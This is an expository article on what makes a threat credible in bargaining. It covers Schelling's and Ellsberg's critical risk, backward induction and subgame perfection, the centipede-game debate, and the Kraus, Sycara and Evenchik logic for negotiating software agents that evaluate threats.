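# Credible threats in bargaining: how beliefs about a threatener's goals and costs make a threat believable

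## What is a threat, and what must its target believe?

A threat is an agent's announcement that it will harm another agent unless its demand is met. Kidnappers, trade unions, tariff negotiators and governments with nuclear weapons all make threats. The agent that makes the threat is the *threatener*, the agent that faces it is the *target*, and the *demand* is what the target must do, or not do, to avoid the harm.

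Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. A strike costs the strikers their wages, and a price war reduces the profits of the firm that starts it. The *execution cost* is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat after the target refuses. The target has reason to doubt that the threatener would accept this loss, because the threat would already have failed to change the target's decision. A *credible threat* is one that the target has reason to expect the threatener to carry out if the target refuses. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on the choices of others, often use the term more strictly, for a threat that the threatener would prefer to carry out once the target has refused.

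Much of the theory comes from the United States in the late 1950s, when the most important threats involved nuclear war. The economists Thomas Schelling, who later won a Nobel prize, and Daniel Ellsberg, known mainly for leaking the Pentagon Papers, did the early work. Both spent time at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, but they arrived at many of the same ideas largely independently, as the mathematician Casselman recounts in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*.

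### Threats, warnings, promises and force

People use the word "threat" for two different kinds of announcement, which Schelling (1956) distinguished in *An Essay on Bargaining*. In the first kind, the speaker announces something it would do anyway in its own interest, as when a country says it will fight if attacked or a firm says it will cut its price if a competitor does. The announcement only informs the other side of incentives that already exist. Such a statement is a *warning*, although Schelling's essay has no separate word for it. The harder case is an announcement of something the speaker has no incentive to do, either before or after the other side refuses, as when a driver says he will ram any car that does not give way or a union says it will call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The speaker makes the threat only because the prospect of mutual harm may change the other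 side's mind.

Whether a statement is a warning or a threat depends on the speaker's preferences. A union that says it will strike is giving a warning if it would gain from striking, but making a threat if its strike fund is empty and a strike would hurt it. Management cannot tell from the words alone which it has heard.

A promise is like a threat, but it offers a benefit instead of harm. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* observe that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. Threats are appealing partly because a threatener that gets its way has nothing to carry out, so it can threaten something far more burdensome to carry out than any reward it could provide. Promises can also be hard to believe. Schelling illustrates this with the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody would lend money to a firm that lacked this right, even though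 it sounds like a disadvantage.

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking what one wants from making someone give it. Taking by force, as a burglar does when he empties a till at night, doesn't depend on what the victim believes. Violence works as coercion only if the victim anticipates it and can avoid it by giving in. Both conditions appear below as terms in an inequality.

Threats also differ in whether they are meant to keep the target from doing something (*deterrence*) or to change what it is already doing (*compellence*). Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that deterrence has failed once the threatener has had to use force, whereas a compellent strategy can include some force. Promises can serve either purpose too. To get North Korea to give up its nuclear programme, a state could threaten to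 cut off aid or offer investment. The distinction matters little to the target's decision, because in either case the target weighs what it would lose by complying, whether that is a plan or a possession.

### A worked example

Ellsberg took one of his examples from a newspaper. In December 1958 a "little old lady" pushed a note through a teller's window in a New York bank. The note said that she had a glass of acid and two men in the bank, and that she would throw the acid in the teller's face and somebody would get shot unless he filled a bag with banknotes. The teller saw a grey-haired woman, a water glass of colourless liquid and about ninety customers, and he handed over $3,420.

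Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), which he gave as a lecture in March 1959, reduces such encounters to four choices. The target can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. For the teller, the best outcome is to refuse and come to no harm, the next best is to hand over the money, and the worst is to refuse and get the acid. This ranking shows that he faces an extortionate threat, but to decide what to do, he also has to know how much worse each outcome is than the one before it.

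A *payoff* is a number that measures what an outcome is worth to a particular agent by that agent's own standards. Zagare stresses in *Game Theory* that an agent can be badly misinformed and have unreasonable objectives and still be rational, as long as it acts to achieve those objectives.

Suppose that if the target complies with a demand, it loses 30 and the threatener gains 30. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 20. If the target refuses and the threatener does nothing, both stay at 0, as if nobody had made a threat.

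| What happens | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The target complies | −30 | +30 |
| The target refuses and the threatener executes | −100 | −20 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |

These numbers meet the conditions for a genuine threat in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI safety. The threatener does best if the target surrenders. Surrender leaves the target worse off than if the threatener had never turned up, which separates the case from an ordinary trade. The threatener would also be better off doing nothing than carrying out the threat.

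### The critical risk

A target that refuses does not know which of the two bottom rows it will end up in, so it has to weigh them by their probabilities. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of getting it. Write p for the probability, as the target sees it, that the threatener executes after a refusal. Then:

- refusing is worth p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 0 = −100p;
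- complying is worth −30.

The target does better to comply when 100p is greater than 30, that is, when p is greater than 0.3. At exactly 0.3 it is indifferent. Ellsberg named this threshold the *critical risk*. In Casselman's reconstruction of the argument, the teller loses 20 if he complies and 100 if the acid is used, so his critical risk is 0.2.

The formal definition appears in Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, where the subject is nuclear war and nobody is blackmailing anybody. Soviet leaders must choose between waiting and striking first. Waiting is a gamble, because the United States might strike in the meantime, while striking first has a known and presumably bad result. The critical risk is the probability of an American strike at which the two options look equally good:

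critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of being struck first)

The target of a threat faces the same kind of choice, with refusal as the gamble and compliance as the known loss. If an unpunished refusal is worth 0, compliance −30 and a punished refusal −100, the formula again gives 30/100.

The payoffs in such a calculation are utilities, not sums of money. Ellsberg used the kind that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced in their founding work on game theory, which represent an agent's preferences among gambles. The end points of the scale are arbitrary, but the position of compliance between them is meaningful. Placing it 30 per cent of the way down means that the target would accept up to a 30 per cent chance of the harm to avoid complying. This figure already reflects any caution on the target's part, so the calculation needs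 no separate allowance for it. Ellsberg did not claim that anybody could measure these utilities precisely. He described his framework as a machine for asking useful questions and for a first test of proposed answers.

### Why doubt does not protect the target

Under this rule, the target should sometimes comply even when it thinks the threatener will probably back down. If p is 0.35, for example, the target expects to lose 35 on average by refusing and 30 by complying, so it should comply. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives the example of Hungary in 1956, where Western governments stayed out of a dispute in which they might have had a legitimate say. On his account, they stayed out because a Soviet military reaction was likely enough, and would have been bad enough, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk. They did not think the Soviet Union was stronger or expect a war to hurt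 the West more.

One rule of thumb in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a short piece on when extortion is feasible, is that the target should have little to gain from refusing compared with what it could lose. In the worked example, a target that refuses gains 30 relative to giving in if the threatener backs down, and loses 70 if the threatener executes the threat. At the critical risk, the odds of execution equal the ratio of that gain to that loss, 30 to 70.

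A small demand can therefore succeed even if the target barely believes the threat. If complying cost 5 instead of 30, a 6 per cent chance of the threat being carried out would be enough to make compliance the better choice. If complying cost 90, the target would do better to refuse even if it were almost 90 per cent sure of being hurt.

A threatener might also try to lower the critical risk by naming a greater harm. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk drops to 3 per cent. Schelling argued that no threat is too large for deterrence, since one that works never has to be carried out, but he made an exception for threats so large that the target stops believing them. For example, a target that puts a 40 per cent chance on a harm of 100 expects to lose 40 by refusing, so it gives in. If it puts only a 2 per cent chance on a harm of 1,000, it expects to lose 20 and refuses.

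How far p is above the threshold also matters. When p is 0.31, complying is better than refusing by only one point, so a slight change in the target's view of its own costs would reverse its choice. When p is 0.9, the margin is 60 points. Ellsberg treated the corresponding margin in the nuclear case as one index of how reliable deterrence was, because with a wide margin, deterrence is more likely to hold if payoffs are misjudged or suddenly change. A threatener that does not know exactly what the target stands to lose has the same reason to aim for a p well above the threshold.

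### Assurance

Complying often does not make a target safe, though the calculation so far assumes that it does. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but cannot trust him to keep quiet, and a prisoner who desperately seeks a way to commit himself to silence. A family asked for ransom in such a case has to wonder whether paying will free the prisoner.

*Assurance* is the target's reason to believe that the harm will not follow if it complies. Lonergan, drawing on Schelling, counts it among the requirements of effective deterrence, alongside clear communication, a grasp of what the adversary values, and credibility. It fits into the example with one more symbol. Let r be the probability that the target suffers the harm of 100 even though it has complied. Complying is now worth −30 − 100r, and refusing is still worth −100p. The target complies only if

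(p − r) × 100 > 30.

A frightening threatener might have p at 0.9 and r at 0.7. The difference, 0.2, multiplied by 100 gives 20, which is less than the 30 the target would give up by complying. The target therefore refuses, expecting to lose 90 rather than 100. A much milder threatener might have p at 0.4 and r at 0.05. The difference is then worth 35, so the target gives in. Once r reaches 0.7, no threat can work on these payoffs, because even certain execution would only make the target indifferent.

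Anything that raises the target's chance of being punished both if it refuses and if it complies therefore does not help the threatener. Lonergan sees this danger in military uses of AI. If a state lets automated systems make decisions about retaliation, its threats may become more credible, provided it can signal this to its adversary. But an adversary that doubts whether anyone could call the systems off has less reason to think that compliance will spare it. Her argument is conceptual and cites no case in which this happened.

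In one of the small games at the end of Schelling's 1956 essay, a threat works only if a promise comes with it. A player called East wants to deter a player called North from a certain move, and can do so only by threatening a punishment that would also hurt East. The threat alone fails because East could take advantage of North if North gave way, and North would rather be punished than let that happen. East must also promise to pass up its own best outcome.

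The inequality also explains why a target may gain from being unable to prove what it has done. Schelling mentions the compulsory secret ballot, which protects voters who fear coercion, though it is a nuisance to those who would like to sell their votes. A thug who cannot see how someone voted cannot make a beating depend on the vote. For the voter, p and r are then equal, so the threat gives him no reason to vote as told, however likely a beating is.

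Compliance can also fail in a less violent way, if the threatener repeats the demand. A target that expects to pay twice expects to pay 60 in total, which doubles its critical risk to 0.6. If it expects to pay four times, the total of 120 exceeds the harm itself, and it should refuse even a threat it fully believes.

### What the target has to estimate

Both p and r are beliefs about the threatener, which the target must form from whatever it can find out. The target must judge, among other things, whether the threatener is able to carry out the threat. The teller could not know whether the liquid was acid or whether there were two men in the bank. If he had thought there was an even chance that the woman could do what she said, and an even chance that she would if she could, p would have been 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the payoffs in the table, that is too low to justify complying, although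 either doubt alone would have left p high enough.

Ability is usually the easier part to demonstrate. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that a state can fight abroad if it has the forces, but to persuade others that it would, despite great harm and risk to itself, it must also have the intention and communicate it. Assurance depends on a different intention, because the target must estimate what the threatener will want once it has been paid. A kidnapper who fears a witness still has a reason to harm the hostage after payment, and a blackmailer who has kept copies of the photographs still has a reason to demand more.

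The target also has to estimate the threatener's execution cost. That cost of 20 doesn't appear in the target's inequality and matters only through its effect on p. The more the target thinks execution would hurt the threatener, the less likely it will think execution is. A threat can still work when execution would hurt the threatener more than the target, as in Schelling's example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one.

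The target must weigh the threatener's loss of 20 against whatever the threatener would gain by carrying out the threat, such as the satisfaction of revenge or a reputation that makes its later threats more effective. A gain worth more than 20 would make carrying out the threat the better choice, but the table includes no such gain. If the target knows that the table's payoffs are complete, it knows that after a refusal the threatener will be choosing between 0 for backing down and −20 for carrying out the threat. On Zagare's account, the target can then safely ignore the threat, however large the threatened harm.

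## Would a rational threatener carry it out after a refusal?

Zagare advises the target to ignore a threat if carrying it out would lose the threatener 20 and gain it nothing. This advice comes from a general method for solving games in which players take turns. The target imagines that it has refused, works out what the threatener would then want to do, and chooses accordingly.

### The threat as a game tree

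A *game tree* is a diagram of who moves when, what each player can choose, and what each knows about earlier moves. *Some introductory notes on game theory*, the appendix to a book on nuclear deterrence, explains that the tree and the players' payoffs at the end of every path together describe the whole game. In the worked example, the target moves first and either complies, which ends the game, or refuses. After a refusal, the threatener either carries out the threat or does nothing.

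This tree does not include the announcement of the threat. In *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) considers adding an announcement to a similar game and concludes that the other player would ignore it because the threat would still not be credible.

A *strategy* is a plan for what a player will do in every situation where they might have to choose, including situations that never arise. The threatener's strategy must therefore include what to do after a refusal, even if the target is certain to comply.

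### Solving the game from the end

*Backward induction* starts with the last decision in the tree. One works out what the player there would choose, replaces the decision with the outcome of that choice, and then repeats the process for the decision before it. The worked example takes two steps.

1. After a refusal, the threatener gets −20 by executing and 0 by doing nothing, so it does nothing.
2. The target can now count on getting 0 if it refuses. Complying would give it −30, so it refuses.

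Both players end up with 0. The probability of execution, p, is zero, well below the critical risk of 0.3.

The harm of 100 does not affect the first step, and lowering the execution cost from 20 to 1 would not help the threatener, because −1 is still worse than 0. Rasmusen makes the same point about nuisance suits, which plaintiffs bring in the hope of a settlement despite having little chance of winning. If a trial would cost the plaintiff more than he can expect to win, he will drop the case when the defendant refuses to settle. The defendant can therefore reject any offer, even if a trial would cost her far more than it would cost him.

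### Why the bluff is still an equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. It was the standard solution for games before Selten's work. The worked example has more than one Nash equilibrium. The table lists the target's payoff first.

| | Threatener plans to execute after a refusal | Threatener plans to do nothing after a refusal |
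|---|---|---|
| Target complies | −30, +30 | −30, +30 |
| Target refuses | −100, −20 | 0, 0 |

The backward-induction solution, at the bottom right, and the outcome at the top left are both Nash equilibria. At the top left, the target complies because the threatener plans to punish a refusal, so refusing would lose the target 100 instead of 30. The threatener has no reason to change its plan either. Because the target complies, the threatener gets 30 whatever it planned to do after a refusal, and it never has to lose 20 by punishing.

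The threatener's plan need not make punishment certain. If it would carry out the threat after a refusal with a probability of at least 0.3, complying is a best reply for the target, and the two strategies again form a Nash equilibrium.

### Selten's stricter test

The German economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such equilibria in a 1965 article on oligopoly by requiring sensible plans in every part of the game, including the parts that play never reaches. A *subgame* is a part of the tree that begins at a single decision and forms a game in its own right. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

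The worked example has two subgames, the whole game and the threatener's decision after a refusal. Planning to carry out the threat is a best reply in the whole game if the target complies, but not in the smaller subgame, where doing nothing gives the threatener 20 more. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the target refuses and the threatener does nothing.

*Some introductory notes on game theory* applies the test to massive retaliation, the American doctrine of answering Soviet challenges with an all-out nuclear attack. In its example, the United States loses 8 if it gives in to a challenge and 10 if it attacks and the Soviet Union strikes back. The threat to attack could deter the Soviet Union in a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because after a challenge the United States would rather lose 8 than 10.

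With a small change to this example, subgame perfection no longer rules out the threat. Suppose the Soviet Union can make either a limited or an unlimited challenge, and the United States cannot tell which it is facing. Submitting costs the United States 4 in one case and 8 in the other, so attacking at a cost of 10 is always worse. But a subgame cannot begin at a decision that the player cannot distinguish from another. The whole game is therefore the only subgame, and the threat to attack is still part of an equilibrium there.

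Selten (1975) acknowledged difficulties of this kind in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he called his earlier use of "perfect" premature. His new definition supposes that every player has a small chance of making a mistake at every decision. If the target in the worked example intends to comply but refuses by mistake 1 per cent of the time, a threatener that plans to carry out the threat expects 0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 20 = 29.5, while one that plans to do nothing expects 29.7. The threatener is no longer indifferent and prefers to do nothing, so the bluff fails. The same reasoning rules out the American threat, because even a rare Soviet challenge would make the United States prefer a plan to submit.

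### A firm that threatens to fight a rival

Economists have long asked whether a monopolist can keep rivals out of its market by threatening a price war. Critics at the University of Chicago argued in the 1950s that it could not, because a price war would hurt the monopolist more than sharing the market. An economics textbook's chapter on game theory describes a version where Coca-Cola has a market to itself and Pepsi is considering entering. Coca-Cola threatens to respond with a hostile advertising campaign that would cost it 25.

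In the first version of the game, Coke spends nothing until Pepsi has entered. In the second, it spends 10 of the 25 beforehand on making the commercial, which leaves only the advertising space to buy.

| What happens | Pepsi's payoff | Coke's payoff, nothing spent beforehand | Coke's payoff, 10 spent beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepsi stays out | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Pepsi enters and Coke shares the market | 40 | 50 | 40 |
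| Pepsi enters and Coke fights | −10 | 45 | 45 |

If Coke has spent nothing, it earns 50 by sharing the market and 45 by fighting, so it would share. Pepsi foresees this and enters. Once Coke has made the commercial, sharing gives it only 40, while fighting still gives it 45, because the 45 already included the price of the commercial. Coke would now fight, so Pepsi stays out. Coke never shows the commercial, but it ends up with 90 instead of 50.

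Any advance payment above 5 would have been enough, since Coke would then get more from fighting (45) than from sharing (50 minus the payment). Pepsi learns nothing new about Coke's character or intentions. Both firms know all the payoffs in both versions, and the threat becomes credible because one payoff has changed.

Paying in advance, as Coke does, would not give the threatener in the worked example a reason to carry out its threat. If it paid its whole execution cost of 20 in advance, it would end up with −20 after a refusal whether or not it carried out the threat. The method works for Coke because fighting earns it 70 before the cost of advertising, compared with 50 from sharing. Rasmusen finds the same limit in nuisance suits. A plaintiff who has paid his lawyer a non-refundable fee in advance will go to trial if he has any chance of winning, but gains nothing by going if he has none.

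### What the test assumes

The target must know the threatener's payoffs to predict what it will do after a refusal. If the threatener in the worked example got satisfaction worth 25 from punishing a refusal, carrying out the threat would be worth +5 to it instead of −20. The same two steps would then lead the target to comply, and the threat would be a warning, because the threatener would prefer to carry it out.

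The target must also know that the threatener will act on those payoffs. The logician Sergei Artemov has proposed a rule for players who lack such knowledge, under which a player chooses the action with the highest payoff it knows it can get. A target that does not know whether the threatener is rational can be sure of −30 if it complies, but only of −100 if it refuses, so it complies. If it knows that the threatener is rational, it can be sure of 0 by refusing. The threatener therefore gains 30 if the target does not know that it is rational. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) starts from Artemov's rule and studies games of this general kind, in which what players know depends on what others choose to disclose.

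The players must also have no later dealings that depend on what happens now. Rasmusen limits his entry game to a single episode that nobody expects to be repeated. A monopolist facing a series of possible entrants might fight the first to discourage the rest, and its payoffs would have to include the benefit of deterring them.

Finally, the threatener must be free to change its mind after a refusal. If it can bind itself beforehand, Rasmusen recommends adding that act to the game tree as an earlier move. In the worked example, the target would then comply, because it would lose 30 by complying and would be certain to lose 100 by refusing. The threatener would gain 30 without losing 20 by carrying out the threat.

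### Does common knowledge of rationality justify backward induction?

In the worked example, the target has to predict only one decision, the threatener's, and the threatener doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. In longer games, players have to reason about each other's reasoning. The usual test case is the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal devised. *Modeling strategic behavior* (2023) gives a short version, played here by Ann and Bob.

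- Ann can stop, which gives her 1 and Bob 0, or go on.
- If she goes on, Bob can stop, which gives Ann 0 and him 10, or go on.
- If he goes on, Ann can stop, which gives her 100 and Bob 1, or go on, which gives her 10 and Bob 1,000.

At her last decision, Ann would stop to get 100 instead of 10. Bob would therefore stop before that to get 10 instead of 1, so Ann should stop at once and take her 1. Both would have done better by going on to the end.

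The best-known defence of this reasoning is Aumann's (1995) *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game where everyone sees all earlier moves, the players reach the backward-induction outcome.

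Critics had been attacking backward induction since the late 1980s. According to *Backward induction in games*, they included the economists Philip Reny and Ken Binmore, who considered the assumptions needed to defend it implausible or even incoherent. The centipede game illustrates their objection. Ann stops because of what she thinks Bob would do if she went on. But if she went on, she would be doing something a rational Ann is not supposed to do, and Bob could no longer take her rationality for granted. He would have stopped because he expected a rational Ann to stop at her last decision, so his choice would be in doubt too.

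Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, argued that a model of a player must allow for irrational as well as rational behaviour. A rational player stays on the expected path because of what would happen if she left it, and if she did leave it, the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence. A little doubt is enough to change Ann's choice in the short centipede game. If she thinks Bob is more than 1 per cent likely to go on, she expects more than 0.01 × 100 = 1 from going on herself, so she should not stop.

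Reny (1992), in *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, imagined a book called "Theory of Games" that anyone could consult to make a rational decision, and asked whether it could ever recommend anything but backward induction. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), he showed that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every play of the game, because some moves, if made, would destroy that belief.

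Aumann's theorem avoids this problem through its definition of rationality. It assumes common knowledge that players are *substantively* rational, meaning that each would choose rationally at every decision, even those the player knows will never come up. In *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, Samet (2005) points out that common knowledge of rationality then survives any departure from the expected path, however many times players act irrationally. He compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who is sure he will never fall off his wall and equally sure that the King's men would put him back if he did. Samet finds no mistake in the proof and thinks Aumann is entitled to his definition, but considers it unusual.

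In reply to this criticism, Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that the centipede game does not need such a strong assumption. Common knowledge that players choose rationally at the decisions they actually reach, which he calls *material* rationality, is enough. Suppose this common knowledge allowed play to reach some later decision but never go beyond it. The player who moves just before that decision would know this and would do better to stop first, so play could not reach it after all. This rules out every decision after Ann's first move, so she stops there.

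However, this weaker assumption does not rule out a bluff. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) describes the kind of model that Aumann uses, in which each possible state of the world specifies every player's full strategy. A model of the worked example could have only one state, in which the target complies and the threatener plans to execute after a refusal. Everything about that state is common knowledge, so the target knows it would lose 100 by refusing, and its choice to comply is rational. The threatener never has to decide whether to execute, so it makes no irrational decision. Both players are therefore materially rational, and the threatener gets its 30.

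Ruling out the bluff requires assuming that the threatener would act rationally after a refusal that never happens. This is a weak assumption in a game this short, because the threatener moves last and doesn't need to predict the target's behavior to see that 0 is better than −20. Even if the refusal surprises the threatener, the comparison stays the same unless it learns something new about its own payoffs. The critics' objection is more serious when someone still has to move after the surprise and must predict what the player who caused it will do next.

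The dispute has narrowed since then. Binmore later argued, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted. He had earlier objected that formal models leave out the context players need to interpret an unexpected move. A slip of the hand, as in Selten's theory of mistakes, gives no reason to expect another, but a player who moved unexpectedly because of unusual goals or poor reasoning may well do so again.

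### Surprising threats and surprising refusals

A threat can itself be the unexpected move. Suppose that making the threat in the worked example lowers the threatener's payoff by 1. By backward induction, the target will refuse and the threatener will then do nothing, which leaves the threatener with −1. It should therefore not make the threat. If the target receives the threat anyway, at least one of its assumptions was wrong, and it has to work out which.

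The defendant in a nuisance suit is in the same position. In Rasmusen's simplest game, the plaintiff never sues, because filing costs money and the defendant will refuse to settle. A defendant who has been sued might expect the plaintiff to give up before trial, but he may have already paid his lawyer or want to be heard in court. Rasmusen concludes that if people do bring such suits, the reason must be something this game leaves out, and the most important possibility is that one side knows something the other does not.

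An apparently irrational move can even benefit a player by raising doubts about what she will do next. In another example from *Modeling strategic behavior*, a player we again call Ann can take 15 or pass the move to Bob. Bob can then end the game with 20 for Ann and 10 for himself, or let Ann choose between two final outcomes. One gives her 10 and Bob 1,000, and the other gives her 9 and Bob 1. By backward induction, Ann would choose her 10, so Bob would give her the choice, and she should therefore take the 15 at the start. But if she passes, Bob may doubt that someone who has just given up 15 will choose 10 over 9. If he plays safe and takes his 10, Ann gets 20 instead of 15. With these payoffs, however, giving Ann the choice is worth more to Bob than 10 unless he is over 99 per cent sure that she would pick the 9.

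The target of a surprising threat needs much less persuading. If the threat raises the target's estimate of p from zero to more than 0.3, the target should comply, and the threatener gains 29 after paying for the announcement. But a threatener who doesn't intend to carry out the threat would gain the same 29. If targets gave in to every unexpected threat, bluffers would soon start making them, and targets could then infer little about the sender from receiving one.

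A threatener can also learn from a refusal. Suppose a union expects to gain from a strike, believes that management knows this, and so expects management to give in. If management refuses, the company may have built up enough stock to sit out a long strike, or it may be unable to afford the wage demand. Either would make the strike less attractive than the union had thought, so the threat may no longer be credible after the refusal.

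Backward induction can show whether a threat is credible only if the payoffs are specified. To know the actual payoffs, the target has to find out what the threatener wants and what it would lose by carrying out the threat.

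## How can an agent check a threat against the threatener's own goals?

A program that negotiates for its owner needs a procedure for judging threats. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) sets one out in formal logic. Its agents are self-interested but may need each other's help to get what they want. When one agent refuses another's request, the requester can try to persuade it by citing a precedent, reminding it of a past promise, appealing to its interests, offering a reward or making a threat. The program that Kraus and colleagues built on this logic tries threats last, because they can be costly to carry out and lose their effect if the agent doesn't follow through.

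### What the agents want

Each agent starts with *desires*, which can conflict. For example, a robot on Mars may want both to dig and to save its battery. The agent selects from its desires a set of *goals* that it can pursue together. Its *intentions* are what it has decided to do or get done. Every goal is also an intention, but an agent can intend something that isn't a goal, such as doing what a threatener demands. Its *preferences* come from numbers it assigns to possible states of affairs, and it prefers the state with the higher number.

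An agent also has *beliefs* about the world and about what other agents believe, want and prefer, any of which can be wrong. Because other agents may lie, the agent works out whether to believe a message before accepting it.

### The rule for making a threat

In one of the paper's examples, a robot with a skilled mechanical hand has to dig in a dimly lit area. It asks a second robot, which has a powerful camera, to scan the area. The second robot refuses because the scan would take time away from its own digging. The first robot then threatens to smash the camera's lens.

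The digger makes the threat because it believes several things about the camera robot:

1. The camera robot has two goals, to dig for its own mineral and to keep its lens intact.
2. Doing the scan would defeat the first goal.
3. The smashing would defeat the second goal.
4. The camera robot prefers the second goal to the first.
5. The camera robot will find the threat credible.

Before the threat, the camera robot could keep to its digging schedule and protect its lens. Now it can keep to the schedule only by risking the lens. If several of the digger's possible actions meet these conditions, it can start with the most harmful one, or start with a milder one and escalate.

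If the camera robot cared more about its digging than about its lens, it would refuse even if certain that the digger would carry out the threat. In the worked example's terms, complying would be worse for it than the harm, so its critical risk would be above 1.

### The rule for believing one

The target has to work out which of its own goals the threatened act would defeat, and which of the threatener's. It then compares what the threatener would lose by the act with what the threatener wanted from the demand. Write *win* for the threatener's goal that the demand serves, and *loss* for the goal that execution would defeat. In simplified notation, the target believes the threat if it believes that

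- the target complies → *win*;
- the threatener executes → not *loss*;
- the threatener prefers *win* to *loss*.

Suppose the scan is worth 30 to the digger, and smashing the lens would use up time and battery power worth 20. The digger values the scan more than the time and power, so under this rule the camera robot should believe the threat. The camera robot also values its lens more than its schedule, so it should give up the schedule and do the scan.

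The target makes this comparison using its beliefs about the threatener, which may differ from the threatener's actual preferences. If the camera robot thought the smashing would leave the digger 40 worse off, it would not believe the threat. A threatener therefore has to estimate what the target believes about it to predict whether a threat will work.

Kraus and colleagues present this as one possible way to evaluate a threat. They also list other things a target should consider, including how much the threatener cares about its reputation.

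### Are layoffs a threat or a warning?

Kraus and colleagues also apply the rule to a wage dispute. A company's management asks the union to drop its request for a wage increase and threatens to lay off employees if it refuses. The union wants the increase, but it cares more about preventing unemployment. It believes that management wants to save money and has no goal of preserving employment. It concludes that it should not ask for the increase and gives it up as a goal, although it may still desire it.

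The rule is easy to apply here because the union thinks that layoffs would not defeat any of management's goals. But the example may be a warning rather than a threat in Schelling's sense. Management says it would have to lay people off to make up for the higher wage bill. If that is true, layoffs would be in its own interest once it had granted the increase.

Whether management would gain from layoffs depends on how much the company would save and how much it would lose in sales. Suppose the layoffs would save 2 million a year. If the company would lose 1 million in sales with fewer workers, management gains by laying people off. If it would lose 3 million, management would rather keep them, and it is making a threat. Even if the union knows that management wants to save money and doesn't care about employment, it also needs to know what the workers are worth to the company to tell which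 case it faces.

The formal version of the example leaves out management's reason for the layoffs. In it, the union believes that asking for the increase will lead to higher wages and prevent management from saving money, and that layoffs cause unemployment. None of the listed beliefs connects layoffs with savings. On those beliefs alone, management would neither gain nor lose from the layoffs, so the union could not predict what management would do.

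Kraus and colleagues distinguish threats from other arguments differently. In another example, one agent tells a second that the whole project will be late if the second insists on doing a certain task. They count this as an appeal to the second agent's interests because the speaker is explaining a consequence, not threatening to cause the delay. Amgoud, Bonnefon and Prade, in *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips, and warnings*, also list warnings as a separate kind of argument.

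Classifying a statement by who would cause the harm does not show whether the speaker would want to cause it. Management would carry out the layoffs itself, yet it might be giving a warning in Schelling's sense. Conversely, in one of the Mars examples, two robots plan to dig at the same site on the same day, which would leave both with almost nothing. One proposes to divide the day and points out what will happen if the other refuses. Kraus and colleagues treat this as an appeal to self-interest, but the bad result will follow only if the speaker also digs. If digging uses any of its resources, the speaker would do better to stay away once it knows that the other robot is coming, so its statement is a threat that it would rather not carry out.

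### Where the rule disagrees with backward induction

In the worked example, the threat is credible under the rule because the threatener would gain 30 from compliance, which is more than the 20 it would lose by carrying out the threat. Backward induction gives the opposite result, because after a refusal the threatener has already failed to get the 30.

The rule therefore compares two things that the threatener never chooses between after a refusal. Under this rule, a threatener could make its threats more believable just by asking for more. A threat made to get something worth only 10 to the threatener would not be credible, since 10 is less than 20, but the same threat made to get something worth 90 would be. Yet in both cases the threatener would face the same choice between −20 and 0 after a refusal.

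The comparison makes more sense before the threatener has made its threat. Suppose that it could bind itself to carry the threat out, and that it thinks the target will refuse with probability q. It then expects

30 × (1 − q) − 20 × q

from making the threat. This is positive as long as q is below 0.6. How much it wants the demand does matter here, because it still has a chance of getting it. So the rule can help to explain why somebody would *make* a threat. It doesn't explain why they would carry it out if they were still free to change their mind.

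In the Mars example, carrying out the threat would also work against the digger's own goal, because smashing the lens would destroy the camera it needs for the scan. After a refusal, the camera robot might still change its mind, but it couldn't do the scan with a smashed lens. The digger therefore has more reason to leave the lens alone the more it values the scan.

Kraus and colleagues also tested their program in a simulated world where agents move blocks around a table. In one example, an agent could have threatened to move a block that another agent wanted to keep in place. The other agent valued that block's position at 25 and could not move it. Kraus and colleagues call the threat credible because moving the block would not conflict with any of the threatener's desires for that period. But the threatener would have no reason to move it either, and the program assumes that every action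 has some cost, so after a refusal the threatener would do slightly better by leaving the block where it was.

### Reputation, prior arrangements and memory

The same paper contains most of what is needed to correct the rule. Kraus and colleagues observe that once a target without memory has refused, the threatener gains nothing from a costly punishment. The only reason to punish would be to keep future threats credible, and this target will not remember the punishment. They conclude that ordinary threats are useless against such a target. This is essentially backward induction, and the same reasoning applies to a target with a perfect memory if the two will never meet again.

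The threatener cares about being remembered only because of what it could win in later encounters, and the one who remembers need not be the target. If a third robot watches the digger smash the lens, it may give in to the digger more readily later, even if the camera robot forgets what happened. An ordinary threat against a forgetful target is therefore hopeless only if nobody else is watching.

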